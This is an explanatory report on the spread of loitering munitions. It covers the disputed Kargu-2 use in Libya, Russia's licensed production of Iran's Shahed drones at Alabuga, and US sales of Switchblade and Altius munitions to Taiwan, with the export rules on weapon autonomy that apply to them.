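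Some specialists doubted that autonomous use of the Kargu-2, even if it had happened, would have been new, because the Harpy had existed for decades. Kallenborn replied that the Kargu recognises objects by machine learning, which might mistake a child in the street for a soldier, whereas a Harpy reacts only to radar. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cited the episode as a reason to settle the definitions soon.

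### How a possibility became a first

Early coverage was often careful. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the episode, "if confirmed", would be the debut of "killer robots". Kallenborn also wrote "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack" in his own article, as quoted in bne IntelliNews's *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'*.

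The campaign group Stop Killer Robots soon repeated the Panel's account without its conditions. In its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, the group wrote that the Panel had "revealed that autonomous weapons systems have been used in Libya". In support, it quoted the Panel's first sentence with an ellipsis in place of words that include "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or". Those words are the main reason for doubt, because they allow for ordinary, remotely piloted drones. Without them, the sentence plainly states that autonomous weapons attacked the retreating fighters. The group may have cut them only to shorten the quotation.

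Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) counts a Ukrainian test in about mid-2024, again "if confirmed", as the first case instead of Libya.

### How the weapon passed the embargo

The Security Council banned arms transfers to Libya in 2011. On November 27, 2019, Türkiye and the GNA signed an agreement on security and military cooperation, and the frigates, air-defence systems and advisers followed. In letters from 2019, the GNA's interior ministry arranged transfers of up to €169.9 million at a time to SSTEK, a Turkish arms group. The Panel was almost certain that the money was for weapons.

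The GNA's consent did not make the transfers lawful. Some states had sent forces into Libya with the GNA's approval, relying on a 2015 resolution that urged governments to combat terrorism there. The Panel considered that the embargo took precedence, because the Council had imposed it under its binding powers. It recorded the Kargu-2 as a violation by Türkiye and also treated Turkish training of GNA troops as a violation.

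It is not known how the Kargus reached Libya, but the Panel traced some of the heavier cargo. The freighter *Bana* had declared a Tunisian port as its destination, but crew members told Italian investigators that they had loaded military vehicles and ten Turkish soldiers at Mersin and sailed to Tripoli, escorted by two Turkish frigates. In June 2020 an EU naval mission tried three times to inspect another ship, the *Cirkin*. Turkish frigates blocked each attempt, and the ship unloaded in Misrata the next day while the port was closed to other traffic.

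Italy seized the *Bana* and arrested its captain. There is no public sign that the Security Council penalised Türkiye or STM for the Kargu-2. The Panel of Experts can only report and recommend. It found that the UAE, Russia and Jordan had also violated the embargo, on Haftar's side, and that the United States had violated it by flying a captured Pantsir out of Libya. The Panel called the embargo "totally ineffective".

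The Panel judged that the Turkish weapons as a whole, rather than the Kargu-2 in particular, were a decisive element in Haftar's defeat in western Libya. The GNA's advantage did not last long. Russian fighter and strike aircraft arrived on Haftar's side in May 2020, the front settled into another stand-off, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in October.

Libya also shows how a supplier can lose track of its weapons. The Panel listed a Polish Warmate loitering munition found there in April 2020 but identified neither its supplier nor its user. The manufacturer confirmed from a photograph that it was a Warmate. Polish defence journalists suspected it had come from Türkiye, which had bought Warmates in 2018. If they were right, Türkiye would normally have needed Poland's consent for the retransfer.

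### Turkish exports since Libya

The publicity does not seem to have hurt sales. STM announced its first export order for the Kargu in July 2021, about two months after the story broke, without naming the customer. Janes, the defence publisher, noticed a control unit with Azerbaijani labels in video of a 2024 exercise in Baku, which suggests Azerbaijan is a buyer. By May 2025 more than ten countries were using the Kargu, according to STM's *KARGU UAV with Armor-Piercing Warhead Secures First Export Deal* (2025).

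A more recent customer, also unnamed in STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU head Europe*, is a member of both NATO and the European Union. STM will adapt the munitions for launch from that country's armoured vehicles and connect them to its battle management software, according to Army Recognition's *Türkiye's STM delivers KARGU and ALPAGU loitering munitions to European NATO country*. This integration makes the buyer depend on STM for updates, so it may give Türkiye more influence after delivery than it has over munitions sold without it. Neither STM nor the Turkish government appears to have published conditions on how customers may use the Kargu, or details of which attack modes the export version has.

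The buyers of Bayraktar drones, among them Azerbaijan, Croatia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, are better known than the Kargu-2's because governments tend to announce purchases of large aircraft. Published terms mostly cover price, training, maintenance and local production. Any limits on targets or onward transfer have generally not been disclosed. Human control is also less in doubt with the Bayraktar drones, since a crew aims and fires the missiles.

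The Kargu has since become harder to reconcile with STM's 2021 statement. In October 2026 the company demonstrated a swarm of 20 Kargus under one operator at a Turkish army exercise, as Firdevs Bulut Kartal reported in *STM'nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu* (2026). The drones detected and classified targets, shared them with one another, split into two groups of ten and struck simultaneously with anti-personnel warheads. These functions go well beyond navigation. The operator may have approved the targets beforehand, but one person could hardly have inspected 20 targets during the final dive.

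### What would prove autonomous use

According to Kallenborn, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A serial number on a wreck could show who made the munition and perhaps who bought it, but investigators would also need to know its software version to determine whether an autonomous attack mode was available.

The best evidence of what happened would be a time-stamped flight log. It could show which mode the crew selected, whether the data link was working and whether anyone sent a command to attack. The explosion may destroy the copy on board, so the operator's control unit would probably be a better place to look, if it keeps a copy. The crew could testify about what they saw and what orders they had. To establish that the weapon killed someone, investigators would also have to match the time and place of the strike to a particular death and rule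 out the artillery and other drones as the cause.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and that two Russian soldiers died. The manufacturer directly described the mode of attack, which the Panel never did for Libya, but the company has an interest in showing that its drones work.

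The evidence in the second case comes from wreckage. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Andrew Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) that investigators who examined debris from this and other attacks found small Nvidia computers and no antennas. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read the code, which showed that the drone had learned to attack targets such as propane tanks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a missing antenna alone would not prove AI guidance, since a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need one either. The missing antenna and the code together make a strong case, though the reading of the code comes from one side in the war. People had still chosen the petrol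 station, and the software picked the exact target once the drone got there.

The same method would not work on a Kargu-2, because the drone carries a radio link however its crew uses it. STM should know which software it delivered, and the Turkish advisers may know which modes the crews used. But when the Panel wrote to Türkiye about arms supplies to Libya, it received either no reply or a reply without details.

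## Iran's Shahed drones in Russia

Iran's best-known drone began as a copy of the Harpy, an Israeli munition. In the mid-2010s Shahed Aviation Industries, which works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, copied the Harpy, added satellite navigation and called the result the Shahed-131. It then enlarged the design into the Shahed-136, according to IISS. Iran began shipping both to Russia in 2022. By 2025 a Russian factory was making thousands of Shahed-type drones a month. In 2026 American forces used their own copy of the Shahed to attack Iran.

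The basic Shahed-136, which Russia calls the Geran-2, is barely autonomous. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there by satellite navigation, using motion sensors to stay on its route if the signal fails. It cannot detect whether the target has moved or who is nearby. The first generation flew at about 185 kilometres an hour, so a planner had to choose a target 1,000 kilometres away more than five hours before impact. The basic version is a one-way attack drone, although many analysts call the Shahed-136 a loitering munition.

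### Finished drones, then a contract

Russia invaded Ukraine with too few attack drones and little capacity to make more. Russian officials went to Iran to inspect its Shahed drones, and the first deliveries reportedly arrived by August 2022, according to *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a satellite-imagery study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Bermudez, Cha and Jun 2026). At this stage, Iran made the whole drone.

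Iran admitted in November 2022 that it had supplied drones, but said it had done so only before the war. That month a Kyiv think tank examined a downed Geran-2 and found that its motor and warhead came from Iran. This did not disprove Iran's claim about the timing, because a wreck can't show when a drone crossed the border. Stronger evidence comes from leaked Russian documents, which contradict the claim if they are genuine. They include a log of broken drones from a shipment that arrived on February 15, 2023, almost a year into the war, according to an August 2023 Washington Post investigation carried by Press Herald.

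In November 2022 Sahara Thunder, a front company for Iran's defence ministry, signed a contract with Alabuga JSC, which manages a special economic zone in the Russian region of Tatarstan, at least 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. *Airborne Axis* (2025), a study by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, puts the price at 108.5 billion roubles, then about $1.75 billion. Iran agreed to provide 6,000 drone kits, blueprints and source code for several components, and 600,000 hours of training, half in Iran and half at Alabuga. The goal was to carry out at least 90 per cent of production in Russia, at a rate of 2,400 drones a year.

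The kits cost about $193,000 each, although Iran has put its own production cost at $30,000 to $50,000. C4ADS thinks the price also covered training, licences and infrastructure. The buyer was getting the source code, which would let it change the drone without Iran's permission. The Post compared the deal to a franchise, though a franchisor normally keeps some control over the product.

The evidence for these terms is better than usual for a secret arms deal. C4ADS used files that a hacking group, Prana Network, took from Sahara Thunder and released in February 2024. It checked them against company records, ship and aircraft movements, and parts recovered in Ukraine, but it does not vouch for them and could not establish who was behind the leak. The Post got its documents from someone who worked on the project in Russia and opposed the war. The Institute for Science and International Security,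 an American research group, reviewed those documents and said they "appear authentic". Both leaks, one from the Iranian side of the deal and one from the Russian side, describe a plan for 6,000 drones.

Sources disagree about the exact price of Russia's drone deal with Iran, which is less certain than the deal's existence. In February 2023, a Russian manager estimated the total at 151 billion roubles, more than half of it for Iran, but this may have included costs outside the contract.

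### Assembly in Russia

Under the plan, Alabuga would first reassemble Iranian drones, then make the airframes itself and fit them with Iranian engines and electronics. Finally, it would build more than 4,000 drones with little Iranian help and deliver them by September 2025.

Alabuga's drone programme started badly. About a quarter of the drones from Iran arrived damaged, and the Russian team lacked the parts and expertise to repair them. Staff unpacked early deliveries on a warehouse floor and posed for photographs to persuade the defence ministry that assembly was under way. Iran was slow to send technical documents, and it sent some smaller Shahed-131s that Alabuga had not wanted.

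By July 2023 Iran had delivered 600 complete drones, and Alabuga had assembled about 300 more using airframes it made on site. The local contribution was mostly the airframe. According to an inventory in the Post's documents, Russia made only four of the 130 electronic components, and Western manufacturers, mainly American ones, made more than 90 per cent of the chips and electrical parts.

Alabuga delivered its 6,000 drones about a year early, though the Institute for Science and International Security had doubted that it would meet the deadline. Training at Iranian facilities probably helped. Around 200 employees and 100 students had trained there by the end of spring 2023.

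### Mass production at Alabuga

Euromaidan Press (2025) gives estimates of the factory's total output for 2023 and 2024, and Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* cites estimates from the Institute for Science and International Security. Aris (2026), in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*, and a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent both rely on Ukrainian military intelligence for the later figures.

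| Date | Shahed-type drones made | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,738 | Euromaidan Press |
| April 2024 | About 4,500 since the start | Iran Watch |
| September 2024 | 5,760 | Euromaidan Press |
| August 2025 | More than 5,500 a month | Egypt Independent |
| August 2026 | About 3,000 a month, counting only the newest jet models | Aris |

Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in stressing the threat, but it also sees what Russia launches. Satellite images support the general trend. Bermudez and colleagues counted two unfinished buildings at the site in late 2021 and up to 116 buildings by early 2026, with housing for about 20,000 workers. They caution that images can't confirm production rates. The zone grew by another 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares*.

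One leak suggests a lower figure than 5,500 a month. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant that could yield 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 per cent by 2029. If both numbers use the same baseline, Russia was making about 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month. The higher estimate may include cheap decoys such as the Gerbera, which Russia sends with its attack drones to distract air defences.

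CNN reported in August 2025 that about 90 per cent of production stages took place in Russia, which matches the target in the contract. NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise* (2025) reports that the cost per drone had fallen from about $200,000 in 2022 to $70,000. But a factory can carry out nearly every stage with imported parts. Frontelligence Insight, in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, identified at least 41 Chinese components and described China as the main outside supplier, with Iran's role reduced to certain supplies and consultations. The same analysts judge that Russia only assembles many of the drones it claims to produce, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production*.

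The engine shows how much the Chinese parts matter. Iran had copied it from a German model, and Alabuga's engineers described making their own version as their most complex task. The state-owned firm Kupol, which builds another Shahed-type drone called the Garpiya-A1, used Chinese engines. Kupol made 2,000 Garpiyas in 2024 and planned more than 6,000 for 2025, according to documents seen by Reuters and cited in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a fair measure of Russia's independence from Iran, but a much weaker measure of its independence from foreign suppliers in general.

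### Cameras, modems and processors

Russia's early changes made the drone sturdier and harder to jam but did not let it choose its target. Engineers waterproofed the airframe and replaced unreliable electronics. They also replaced the Iranian anti-jamming antenna with a Russian one and later with a more capable Chinese model. These antennas detect the direction of interference and filter it out.

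Cameras and data links affect human control more, and at first they can increase it, because an operator can redirect the drone or abandon the strike. Investigators have found Chinese modems on Geran-2s that could let several drones relay signals to one another. They have also found mobile-phone modems with SIM cards, whose exact purpose IISS could not establish, and at least one Shahed with a Starlink satellite terminal.

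Onboard processors could reduce the operator's role again. In 2025 investigators reported a Shahed with an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer that can analyse images during flight. Iran had made the drone, and IISS thinks it was probably tested in combat in Ukraine, which suggests that Iran kept developing the design after transferring it to Russia. Tom's Hardware reported a Ukrainian military official's claim that a version called the MS001, perhaps the same model, identifies targets on its own. Nvidia replied that it sells these computers to students, developers and start-ups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor caught breaking export rules.

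The newest models are jet-powered. The Geran-5 can reach 600 kilometres an hour and carry a 90-kilogram warhead about 1,000 kilometres. It has thermal cameras and AI-powered target recognition, according to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia's jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. The recognition software might correct the final aim, so that the drone hits a particular transformer rather than the middle of a substation, or it might search an area and choose something to attack. Cameras and a processor are compatible with both uses, but correcting the aim is the more modest explanation, and it fits a weapon that Russia still uses mostly against fixed sites.

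The drones' speed has probably mattered more to Ukraine so far than their software. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said Ukraine shoots down only about 60 per cent of the jet-powered drones, compared with 90–95 per cent of other models, according to h.ua's *Іран попросив у Росії «Герань-5» проти Ізраїлю та США* (2026). The jet-powered drones can outrun many of the cheap interceptor drones that Ukraine uses and now sells abroad.

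### The V2U

The evidence for autonomous targeting is stronger for the V2U, a Russian loitering munition outside the Shahed family. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the drone's parts and said that the drone uses AI to select targets autonomously (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine's intel reveals inside look at Russia's new V2U strike drone*, 2025). Russian forces were using it at the time around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine.

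Unlike the Geran, which can do its basic job without a camera or an image processor, the V2U depends on both. It finds its way by visual navigation, according to UNITED24 Media, and carries a Jetson computer and a rangefinder. It has only one satellite navigation module. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* quotes the Ukrainian agency as saying that this "probably indicates" Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of jamming. A munition used close to the front also has more need to recognise its targets than a drone aimed at a power station, because they may have moved since launch.

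Even so, the parts do not prove that the V2U chooses its own targets. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, notes that the camera and Jetson together can enable computer vision, and that many companies developing AI for defence use the same kind of computer. An operator can also fly the V2U by video over a Ukrainian mobile network, so a particular strike may have been flown manually. The claim that it selects targets comes from one side's intelligence service. Readable code, like that from the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, would be much stronger evidence than a list of components. The V2U can probably select targets autonomously, but how often it has done so is unknown.

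### What Iran lost and gained

Iran's main loss was control over the drones Russia produced. A Western intelligence source quoted by The Jerusalem Post described "a gradual loss of control for Iran over the final product" and said that Moscow wanted to "free itself from future negotiations with Tehran". China had needed Israel to service its Harpys, but Russia had drawings, source code, trained staff and its own factory. Iran could still have withheld components, but that threat was much weaker because Russia could get them from Chinese suppliers.

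The deal also did not earn Iran much loyalty from Russia, which kept its distance when Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025. A European intelligence official said in a report carried by WTOP that Iranian officials felt "deeply disappointed".

Iran received 36 billion roubles of Alabuga's initial investment as an advance, and Alabuga paid partly in gold. Iran also learned which tactics worked against Ukraine's air defences, including Western systems. British defence intelligence assessed that Russia almost certainly gave Iran training and intelligence before the 2026 war, including on drones and electronic warfare. According to Politis' *FT Investigation Claims Russia Secretly Helped Iran Develop Hypersonic Missiles*, leaked correspondence points to Russian help with a missile programme too. If the report is accurate, that help could be worth more to Iran than the original drone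 contract.

Russia may also be sending drones to Iran. In March 2026, *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says* (Judah, Foy and colleagues, 2026) reported that Russia was close to completing a shipment, though the type of drone was unknown. The New York Times had a similar account from European officials, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026). The Kremlin called the reports "false news stories". Antonio Giustozzi, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said the Iranians need better drones rather than more of them (RUSI, *Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says*, 2026).

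The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Iran had asked Russia for advanced Gerans to use against Israel and the United States. There is more evidence for the request than for any delivery of those models. Kyiv Post writes that Russia is already re-exporting improved Gerans to Iran, but it doesn't document a shipment. If Russia agrees to the request, Iran will become a customer for its own design, and Russia will be able to set the conditions.

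### North Korea, armed groups and the American copy

North Korea may be next to learn how to make the Shahed, because it has reportedly supplied workers to Alabuga. In November 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia planned to bring in 12,000 North Korean workers. Bermudez and colleagues say that what any North Koreans do there remains unknown, but they think it more likely than not that North Korean designers and engineers have visited to study production. Such visits would transfer know-how without any contract for the design. There is no firm evidence that North Korea has started to build Shaheds.

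Iran has also supplied one-way attack drones to armed groups in Iraq, Lebanon and Yemen. IISS reports that the Houthis in Yemen learned to produce only simpler Iranian-designed drones, such as the Sammad, whereas Russia learned to produce the Shahed-136. Recipients evidently need a capable industry to make much use of drone designs, which limits how far production can spread, although almost anyone can still receive finished drones.

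The United States copied the Shahed without Iran's help. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, based its Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) on a captured Iranian airframe, according to DroneXL (2026). Each drone costs about $35,000. The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026) reports that the US military set up a task force in December 2025 to use LUCAS, which an American official said would "flip the script on Iran".

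American forces first used the LUCAS drone in combat on February 28, 2026, in the opening strikes of the war with Iran. US Central Command announced that its drones, "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones", were delivering "American-made retribution". Iran responded with Shaheds, some of which hit the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain, according to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that by mid-March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce the LUCAS.

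DroneXL says the LUCAS has "autonomous AI flight controls and swarm coordination". Neither capability means the drone chooses its own targets, and the United States has not disclosed exactly what it used the drones for. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reports that a video online by March 2 showed one lying in the Iraqi desert, so others may get the chance to examine it.

### Resolution 2231 and the return of sanctions

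UN Security Council Resolution 2231 already restricted this kind of transfer when Iran began supplying drones to Russia. The resolution endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and limited Iran's arms trade for fixed periods. The limits on ordinary conventional arms ended in October 2020, but until October 18, 2023, states still needed the Council's advance approval to move certain missiles, drones and related technology into or out of Iran. The list of restricted items came from the Missile Technology Control Regime and included drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

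Ukraine, the United States, Britain and France argued that the restriction clearly covered the Shahed-136 and that nobody had asked the Security Council for approval. Iran replied that the restriction applied only to items that could contribute to delivering nuclear weapons, and that its drones could not. Russia denied using Iranian drones and said that the UN Secretariat had no mandate to investigate wreckage in Ukraine. The Western reading seems closer to the text, because the resolution covered everything on the list and mentioned nuclear delivery separately, to catch items not on the list. Under that reading, the drawings and source code also needed approval. But Russia, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto any attempt to enforce the rule.

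The disputed UN ban on the transfer expired on schedule in October 2023, less than a year after the Alabuga contract. Iran and Russia could then continue the transfer without it.

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a procedure in the nuclear deal for restoring earlier UN sanctions. The 30-day process was due to end on September 27, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 18, 2025* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records the return of the UN arms embargo on Iran that year. Russia and China maintain that the snapback was legally void. The embargo came too late to affect the Shahed much, since most of the production was already in Russia. It bears more directly on arms transfers from Russia to Iran, and Western governments would presumably regard any Russian delivery of Gerans to Iran as a violation.

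National sanctions also lagged behind the trade. The US Treasury sanctioned Sahara Thunder in April 2024. The company changed its name and was being wound up by April 2025, which C4ADS thinks may clear the way for a successor. Washington did not sanction Alabuga JSC until January 2025, months after the factory had built the 6,000 drones in the contract. Payments had gone through a company in the UAE or been made in gold, and Russian military aircraft had flown in many of the drones, so other governments had few chances to intercept them.

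Controls on parts were another way to slow production, but none of the electronic components on Alabuga's list appeared to be only for military drones. The United States had banned nearly all electronics exports to Russia, yet a Russian planning document listed two American distributors as possible suppliers.

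## American loitering munitions for Taiwan, and the loosening of US export rules

Since 2024, Taiwan has ordered about 3,000 drones from the United States in three deals, and roughly 2,500 of them are loitering munitions. The sales follow a procedure that leaves public records at several stages. Taiwan is buying finished drones, with American staff to help run them, whereas Russia bought the Shahed's drawings and source code along with the drones and soon had little need of Iran.

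Over the same period, the United States has loosened its rules on exporting much larger drones, arguing that buyers it refuses will go to China or Türkiye. The Taiwan sales are a poor test of that argument, because Taiwan is very unlikely to buy weapons from China. They better illustrate what a US government sale involves and how little of the procedure deals with autonomy.

### From request to delivery

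A sale begins when the buyer sends a formal letter of request or raises the matter informally with the American officials who handle arms sales at the local embassy. Taiwan has no formal diplomatic relations with the United States, so it buys through its representative office in Washington.

The Pentagon then decides whether the buyer may have the technology, a process described in *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The army, navy or air force, whichever owns the technology, assigns an officer to look for an existing policy or an earlier sale that covers the request. One official estimated that more than 70 per cent of cases continue earlier sales, such as support or updates for equipment the buyer already has, and officers approve them on that basis. If the officer finds neither, the service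 must adopt a new policy, refuse, or send the request to specialists in the technology. Any specialist can block the sale, although officials often look for a substitute part, such as a different radio, that would remove the objection. About 7,000 cases a year go through some version of this review.

The government then notifies Congress of the larger sales. Congress has 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking a sale to Taiwan, according to *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, December 2025 Update*, which Gomez and O'Connor (2025) wrote for the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice blocking a sale takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

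On June 18, 2024, the Pentagon notified Congress of two sales to Taiwan. One was for 720 Switchblade 300s and 101 control units, at $60.2 million, according to the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2024). The other was for the Altius 600M-V, a larger loitering munition made by the American company Anduril, at $300 million. The Altius notice in the Congressional Record doesn't include a quantity, but the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's public announcement, *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2024), lists "up to 291."

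If Congress doesn't object, the US government sends the buyer a letter of offer, and the sale becomes binding when the buyer signs the letter. Contracts for both munitions appeared on Taiwan's procurement website in October 2024. Offers expire, which gives the buyer's politicians some power over the sale. In March 2026, offers for howitzers and two kinds of anti-tank missile were within days of lapsing when a committee of Taiwan's legislature agreed to let the defence ministry sign them, according to O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Weekly Arms Update*. O'Connor, Gomez and colleagues reported in *Abrams and ALTIUS Delivered, But Further Delays Emerge* that a dispute over a special budget was by then delaying American sales worth more than $10 billion.

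The first Altius drones reached Taiwan in August 2025, 14 months after the notice. Taipei Times (2026) reported in March that all 291 had arrived, ahead of the contract's 2027 deadline. But some came without battery chargers because the chargers contained Chinese-made components, and American technicians had to travel to Taiwan to service the drones. The military said the Altius hit all its targets in later live-fire drills, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Tests US-Made Attack Drones in Live-Fire Exercises*.

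The Switchblades have had more early problems. Taiwan's military police had 66 by September 2025, and the army was due to get 150 by the end of that year and another 469 by the end of 2026. Several crashed during training in August 2026 after losing their signal or having trouble switching frequency, according to a Taiwanese press report cited by O'Connor, Brown and Bell (2026) in *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update*. According to the same press report, the final batch was expected by the end of September. O'Connor, Brown and Bell could not verify that it had arrived, and their October update still listed the sale as unfinished.

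The third deal is much bigger. In December 2025 the Trump administration notified Congress of more than $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, the largest such package so far by value, including $1.1 billion for two further types of Altius. *Jets and Munitions Begin Delivery* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that on August 27, 2026, Taiwan signed the offer for 1,554 Altius-700M loitering munitions and 478 Altius-600 reconnaissance drones. Taiwan expects deliveries by the end of 2026, but the final deadline is reportedly 2033.

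A president can also hold back a sale before notifying Congress. A further package worth about $14 billion has been waiting since at least February 2026. Kyodo News reported that Beijing threatened to call off a September summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump if Washington approved new sales. Anduril's co-founder, Palmer Luckey, raised the stalled package with Trump in person. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the pending sales were still under review while Washington weighed them against its own stockpiles and production capacity. That may be true, but the delay also suits Beijing. China is now pressing the United States to withhold arms from Taiwan, much as the United States pressed Israel in 2005 into dropping an upgrade of China's Harpys.

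### What Taiwan paid for each munition

The notices to Congress give ceilings, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs the sales programme, says the final price will be lower. Taipei Times (2024) reported contract values of NT$1.74 billion for 685 Switchblades and NT$3.53 billion for the 291 Altius. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, those come to about $54 million and $110 million. Dividing each package by the number of drones gives these averages:

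| Package | Drones | Notified ceiling | Ceiling per drone | Signed contract | Contract per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300, June 2024 | 720 notified, 685 contracted | $60.2 million | $84,000 | About $54 million | $79,000 |
| Altius 600M-V, June 2024 | 291 | $300 million | $1.03 million | About $110 million | $377,000 |
| Altius-700M and Altius-600, December 2025 | 2,032 | $1.1 billion | $541,000 | $876 million | $431,000 |

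All of these prices cover more than the munition. The Switchblade package includes roughly one control unit for every seven rounds, along with spares, manuals, training, acceptance testing, transport, and visits by eight US government and two company representatives for up to five years. According to the notice, the extras other than the control units cost only $4.7 million, so most of the money is for hardware. Bode and Watts had put the price of the Switchblade 300 at around $50,000, and the control units probably account for much of the difference. The 35 rounds missing from the contract match the 35 listed in the notice as "fly-to-buy", presumably for test flights before Taiwan accepts the rest.

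The Altius is harder to price because the notice does not break down the cost of its package, which includes launchers, trailers, ground control stations, unarmed training aircraft, chargers and twelve company representatives for up to two years. The earlier contract may not cover the whole package, since Taiwanese press reports say the 2026 contract probably covers only the physical systems. Taiwan therefore probably paid between $377,000 and $1.03 million for each Altius with its share of the support. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the $35,000 cost of the American copy of the Shahed.

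Unit prices calculated from the notices can mislead because the notices give maximum values. By that measure, an Altius cost about half as much in the second deal as in the first, but the average price under the contracts rose by about 14 per cent. Even the contract comparison is rough, because the second deal mixes a larger munition with unarmed drones.

Low prices can also keep a sale below the size at which Congress must be notified. When the Pentagon sent the 2024 notices, the law required them for sales of at least $14 million in "major defense equipment", or $50 million in defence articles of any kind. The Altius notice lists no major defense equipment, so only the $50 million threshold applied. An order for 100 Altius at the contract price would have come to about $38 million, and the law would not have required a notice. A bill under discussion in March 2026, the Porcupine Act, would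 raise the thresholds for Taiwan further.

### Where autonomy comes up

If officials consider autonomy at all during a sale, they most likely do so in the release review, which isn't public. GAO's examples of technologies with their own specialist reviews are stealth, communications security, night vision, satellite positioning and items covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime. An Altius has an infrared camera, a radio and a navigation module, so it could need several of those reviews. GAO does not mention a review for software that recognises or selects targets, although its list isn't complete.

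This review had ended before Congress received the two notices in 2024. The technical annex to each notice ends with a statement that the United States has already authorised everything in the package for release to Taiwan. The Congressional Record published the annexes on July 11, a week before the 30-day notification period ended.

The Switchblade annex describes human approval fairly clearly. The operator watches live video and can "fly to the target area, loiter, wave off, or engage a target". The Altius annex is vaguer. It says the system "leverages autonomy to allow a single operator to control multiple UAVs simultaneously", which could mean that the aircraft fly themselves while one person approves each attack, or that one person supervises several attacks at once. A senator could not tell which from the annex. It also lists a dash speed of 1,851 kilometres an hour for the propeller-driven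 Altius, about one and a half times the speed of sound, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point that nobody caught.

Both annexes contain an identically worded warning that an advanced adversary who obtained the technology might develop countermeasures or a similar weapon. That is a sensible concern for munitions stored about 160 kilometres from China, but it doesn't address whether a person chooses the target. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's (2025) notice for the third deal doesn't mention autonomy, though it lists an infrared "seeker/tracker" on the Altius-700M, a part that could support terminal guidance.

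Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before American forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks. An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

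For exports, the directive mostly relies on the release review. Under it, foreign sales "will be approved in accordance with existing technology security and foreign disclosure requirements". It also makes the under secretary of defense for policy responsible for approving the Pentagon's position on such sales. That official takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons, so someone who knows the subject could raise the question of autonomy. But the directive sets no separate test for exporting autonomy and doesn't require buyers to promise anything about human control. It applies only to organisations within the Pentagon, so if an Altius has a mode that needs no operator approval, the directive would not stop a Taiwanese crew from using it, although the signed sale agreement, which isn't public, might.

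The paragraph on exports cites another directive, which covers a steering group for difficult technology-release cases. Officials told GAO that the group had not been effective at resolving stalled cases, and the Pentagon has been setting up a replacement.

The crashes in Taiwan show why buyers may want more autonomy than the 2024 notices describe. A Switchblade depends on the radio link to its operator, which China would try to jam in a war. Software that let the munition finish an attack after losing the link would help. If that software made the Switchblade autonomous, American forces would normally need the senior review before fielding the new version. Neither 2024 notice mentions later software updates for Taiwan.

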